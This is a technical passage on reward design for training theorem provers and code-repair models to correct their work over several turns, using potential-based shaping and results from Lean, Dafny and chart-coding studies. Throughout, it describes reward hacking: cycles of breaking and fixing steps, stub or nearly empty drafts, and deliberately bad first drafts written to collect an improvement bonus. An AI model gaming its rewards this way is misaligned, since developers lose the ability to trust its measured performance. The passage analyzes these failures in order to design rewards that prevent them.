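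A large bonus for success can make the accepted proof score highest again, but only if the developer also caps the error count. Otherwise the model can always write a first draft with more errors, for example by citing more theorems that don't exist. The bonus also has no effect when every episode fails. Suppose four episodes all end with two errors, and their first drafts had 12, 5, 5 and 5. Their rewards are 10, 3, 3 and 3, so GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same advantages they would get if only the first had ended in a proof.

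A developer might also reward improvements without penalizing setbacks, perhaps to avoid punishing useful experiments. The model can then earn reward by repeatedly breaking a step and fixing it. If its drafts have 3, 6, 3, 6 and 3 errors, it earns 3 points for each drop from 6 to 3, or 6 in total, even though it ends with as many errors as it started with. Fixing the original 3 errors directly would earn only 3 points.

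Because of masking, a correct repair can raise the error count. In the earlier `rotate` example, replacing `left` with `refine` was the right move, but it raised the count from one to three. A rule that ignores setbacks wouldn't penalize that repair, but it also wouldn't penalize the model for breaking something on purpose, because the error count alone doesn't show whether an edit exposed hidden mistakes or created new ones.

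This kind of loop is an old problem in reinforcement learning. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to collect the reward repeatedly by riding in circles.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward. Their solution is the potential-based shaping mentioned earlier, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. It uses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, which here means the current draft. The notes *Inverse RL* give the formula for the added reward when the model moves from state s to state s′:

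F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards, and γ = 1 means no discounting.

For proof repair, the simplest potential is minus the error count, starting at zero before the first draft. With γ = 1, a first draft with 12 errors receives a reward of −12, and a revision that reduces the errors to two receives +10. The total is −2, the same as for an episode that starts with five errors and ends with two. Penalizing the first draft for its errors therefore removes the advantage of starting with a bad draft.

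The formula also counts every increase in errors as a loss. If the error count goes 3, 6, 3, 6, 3, the model loses 3 points each time it breaks a step and earns 3 each time it fixes the step, so it gains nothing from the cycle.

The potential must also be the same at the end of every episode, whatever the last draft looks like. It is usually set to zero, so the last step gives back the points still deducted for remaining errors. The table shows the added reward under each version of the rule, excluding any separate reward for success.

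| Errors in each draft | Improvements only | Improvements and setbacks | First draft also charged | Potential also zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 2 (fails) | 10 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 5, 3, 2 (fails) | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3, 6, 3, 6, 3 (fails) | 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 0 (accepted) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last condition gives every episode the same total, so episodes differ only in the reward for success. Without it, the total is minus the number of errors in the final draft. This is the raw error count again, so the model could score −1 by replacing its final draft with a stub that has one error.

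Suppose the developer discounts rewards by multiplying each turn's reward by a further 0.9, but leaves the discount factor γ out of the formula. A model that goes from six errors to three and back to six earns 3 points and then loses only 2.7, so it gains 0.3 for ending where it began. With γ in the formula, the model gets the same total as it would for leaving the six errors in place for two turns.

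The end condition also matters more with discounting. If the potential isn't reset to zero, the total is −γ^T × E_T, which gets closer to zero as the number of drafts T grows. With γ = 0.9, an episode that ends with six errors scores −3.94 after four drafts and −2.09 after ten. The model could improve its score by adding drafts that change nothing.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any added reward without this form can make a worse strategy look best, unless the developer knows more about the task. So small adjustments to a reward for fewer errors, such as not penalizing setbacks, generally lose the guarantee.

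### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee has a serious drawback for a prover trained with GRPO. If each episode gets one reward and the added part is always zero, the advantages are the same as with a binary reward, so the model still learns nothing from a group in which every episode fails.

The added reward can matter if the training method gives each turn its own credit. One way is to train a second model, called a value function, to predict the future reward from each state. Rewards for progress can then help it learn sooner which drafts are promising. This may be difficult in practice, though. When Ma and colleagues used a value function with their own reward, which doesn't use potentials, the training reward rose but the share of held-out problems solved fell. They found that the value function learned to predict the large penalties for cheating, which is easy to spot from a program's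 surface features, but its predictions mostly didn't reflect how much of the proof was complete.

A simpler method would credit each turn only with the reward it adds. This loses the guarantee, because the model no longer gets credit for what a revision makes possible later. Replacing `left` with `refine` would earn −2, so training would discourage an edit the proof needed.

As a middle course, the developer can give credit only when a draft has fewer errors than any earlier draft in the episode. The sequence 3, 6, 3, 6, 3 then earns nothing, but a prover can still earn more by starting with a bad draft. If the developer also subtracts the first draft's error count, the total becomes minus the lowest error count in the episode, which is the best-draft rule. Neither rule has the guarantee, and both have all the weaknesses of the error count.

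### What prover developers have done

Developers of Lean provers have mostly avoided these problems by not rewarding partial improvement. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, also trained correction as a separate task. In reinforcement learning, half of the inputs contain only a theorem, and the model has to write a whole proof. The other half also contain a failed proof from an earlier version of the model and Lean's error message, and the model has to correct the proof.

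Each answer is a single attempt with its own reward, so there is no reward to divide between turns. The model also can't gain by writing a bad first draft, because it didn't write the draft it has to correct. But the failed proofs come from a fixed collection, so as the model improves, its own mistakes may become less like the ones it practises on.

With 32 tries per problem, the larger of their two models solved 88.1% of miniF2F without correction and 90.4% with up to two rounds of correction. On PutnamBench, correction raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 57. Correction used extra computation, but the limit per try rose only from 30,000 tokens to 40,000. Without correction, the model needed 128 tries to reach 90.5% on miniF2F. These results are more encouraging than those of Li and Li, whose untrained models did no better with repair than with fresh attempts.

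Lin and colleagues also tried training on whole episodes with several turns, but describe their early versions as "immature". They mention engineering problems, such as generating many episodes of different lengths at the same time, and say that multi-turn training still needs to be shown to work.

Ji and colleagues included the correction in the episode when they trained Leanabell-Prover-V2. The model reasons about the theorem and writes a proof, then the training program runs Lean and inserts the result into the text. If the proof failed, the model continues from there and writes a second version. The main reward is the success-or-failure one described earlier, with a smaller reward for correct formatting. Training skips the tokens Lean produced, so the model doesn't learn to imitate error messages.

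Ji and colleagues also found that training stability depends on how an episode's reward is spread over its tokens. Episodes with a correction are much longer than those without. When the training signal was first averaged within each episode, each token in a long episode counted for less, and training collapsed. Giving every token the same weight, regardless of episode length, kept training stable.

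The 2026 prover in *Compile to Compress* can correct a proof over many rounds. Each round uses only the theorem, the last failed proof and its error message, so later rounds have the same kind of input as the first. This suggests that a developer could train the model on each correction separately, as Lin and colleagues did, and still use it for long series of repairs.

### A multi-turn run that mostly improved first attempts

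Max Tan's thesis on Dafny, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the most detailed published account of rewarding a whole series of attempts. The model had up to four attempts at each program. After a failure, it received the original problem, its latest program and Dafny's messages, but not its earlier attempts.

If the first success came on attempt T, that attempt earned 0.75^(T−1), which is 1 for the first attempt, 0.75 for the second, 0.56 for the third and 0.42 for the fourth. As in the single-turn run, a program that built but did not succeed earned 0.1. Unreadable output or cheating earned a negative reward.

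A steep enough discount discourages a model from adding needless attempts. Suppose an episode's reward is the sum over its attempts. A model that could succeed immediately would earn 1 by doing so, but only 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85 if it first submitted a program that only builds. With a milder discount of 0.95 per attempt, delaying would raise its reward to 1.05.

Under GRPO, however, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount when only one episode in a group succeeds and the others earn zero. So on the hardest problems, the discount does almost nothing to favor early success.

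The thesis reports that the verified pass rate rose from 9.7% in the earlier single-turn run to 31.1% in this one. The earlier model had 7 billion parameters and one attempt, while the later model had 30 billion parameters and four attempts. The reward and training software were also different. Tan says the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multi-turn training. A better guide is the larger model's own progress, from 5.4% of held-out problems solved within four attempts before training to 31.1% afterwards.

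Very little of that progress came from repair, as the logged episodes show.

| Outcome | Training episodes | Held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Verified on the first attempt | 242 | 87 |
| Failed at first, verified later | 14 | 3 |
| Never verified | 544 | 230 |
| Total | 800 | 320 |

When the first attempt failed, the model later succeeded only 2.5% of the time in training and 1.3% of the time on held-out problems. The average number of turns fell from 3.86 to 3.14. First-attempt successes explain nearly all of this fall, because if 27% of episodes end after one turn and the rest use all four, the average is 3.18. The thesis instead suggests that the model was using its repair attempts more efficiently.

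In 293 of the 558 training episodes that began with a failure, the model later reduced its answer to an empty or nearly empty edit. In one example, it first wrote a serious program with a loop whose invariant Dafny couldn't prove, then replaced the code with almost nothing for the remaining three attempts. The first of these replacements still built, so it would have earned the same 0.1 reward as the serious program. This reward didn't encourage the model to keep useful work after a failure, though the thesis doesn't test whether that caused the nearly empty edits.

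Another, simpler explanation for the lack of repair is that the model had few chances to learn it. About 95% of the successful training episodes succeeded on the first attempt, so nearly all of the positive signal went to first attempts.

### Does rewarding correction weaken first attempts?

If only the final draft is rewarded, the first draft matters only for what it contributes to the final one, so a model could become careless with it because it expects another chance. Ji and colleagues measured both drafts and also trained the same two provers with ordinary reinforcement learning, so their results allow a rough test of this. All figures are for miniF2F with 32 tries.

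| Starting prover | Before training | Ordinary training | Correction training, first draft | Correction training, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina | 63.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 76.6% |

First drafts solved fewer problems after correction training than after ordinary training, by about two for Kimina and less than one for DeepSeek. Differences this small could easily be noise. The second draft added nine solved problems for Kimina and three for DeepSeek, but it also took extra computation. A fairer comparison would give the prover with ordinary training more tries to match that computation.

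Ma and colleagues compared the first and last quarters of held-out episodes in four training runs. The final column of this table combines their figures to estimate how many episodes ended in a verified program.

| Run | First submission verified | Recovered after a failed first submission | Verified in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 52.8% → 66.9% | 38.2% → 53.7% | 71% → 85% |
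| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 46.8% → 42.9% | 42.9% → 47.2% | 70% → 70% |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 58.7% → 82.5% | 27.6% → 89.3% | 70% → 98% |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 0.7% → 19.4% | 9.1% → 48.8% | 10% → 59% |

In three of the runs, first submissions and recoveries both improved, so improving one doesn't have to make the other worse. The exception is annotation repair on DafnyBench, where first submissions got a little worse and recoveries offset the loss. A model that relies more on later turns would show this pattern, but a change of four points is weak evidence. These models could also run the verifier before submitting, so a first submission may already have been revised.

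Unlike Tan's model, these models learned to repair. The two projects differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but in three of these runs the model could already repair 28% to 43% of failures at the start, so it had many more successful repairs to learn from. The fourth run started at only 9% and, as noted earlier, probably relied on partial credit at first.

### A case of deliberately bad first drafts

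The clearest evidence of harm comes from outside theorem proving. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python code that reproduces a chart from a picture of it. The model saw the result of running its code and then wrote a second version. A score out of 100 measured how closely the text, colours, layout and chart type matched the original.

They compared several ways of rewarding the two drafts. The improvement bonus in the table adds a fixed 0.1 to a score between 0 and 1 whenever the second draft beats the first.

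| What training rewarded | First draft runs | First draft's score | Second draft's score | Second draft repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft only | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9% |
| Second draft and improvement bonus | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% |
| Second draft, bonus and half of first draft's score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6% |
| Corrections of a shared first draft | 91.7% | 79.8 | 82.6 | 16.8% |
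| Shared first draft, then second draft only | 94.3% | 83.7 | 86.0 | 21.6% |

With the improvement bonus set to only 0.1, the model learned to write very poor first drafts, more than a third of which didn't run. Its second drafts were as good as before, so the bonus mainly taught it to waste the first turn. Rewarding E₁ − E_T has the same flaw.

Rewarding the first draft as well stopped the sabotage, much as penalizing errors in a proof's first draft would. But the model then repeated its first draft more than half the time. Tang and colleagues explain that the model was initially bad at correction, so changing code that already ran was more likely to hurt than help, and repeating it was safer.

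Their solution was to train correction separately at first. The current model wrote one first draft, and every attempt in the GRPO group was a correction of that draft. Training updated only the corrections, so the model couldn't benefit from making the first draft worse. They then trained on whole episodes and rewarded only the final draft. This gave the best second drafts of any method they tried.

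Even so, first drafts were slightly worse. The final version of their model scored 83.5 on its first draft and 84.8 on its second, while a version trained to write only one draft scored 84.3. A developer who lets the model revise its work would probably accept the lower first-draft score, but one who needs a single fast answer might not.

The same approach would suit a Lean prover. It also avoids one weakness of Lin and colleagues' method, because the failed drafts always come from the current model. But it needs a model that can already repair some proofs. If a prover fixed only 2.5% of its failed drafts, as Tan's model did in training, all eight corrections in a group would fail about 82% of the time. Supervised training on repairs, as in Wang and colleagues' work, could raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins.
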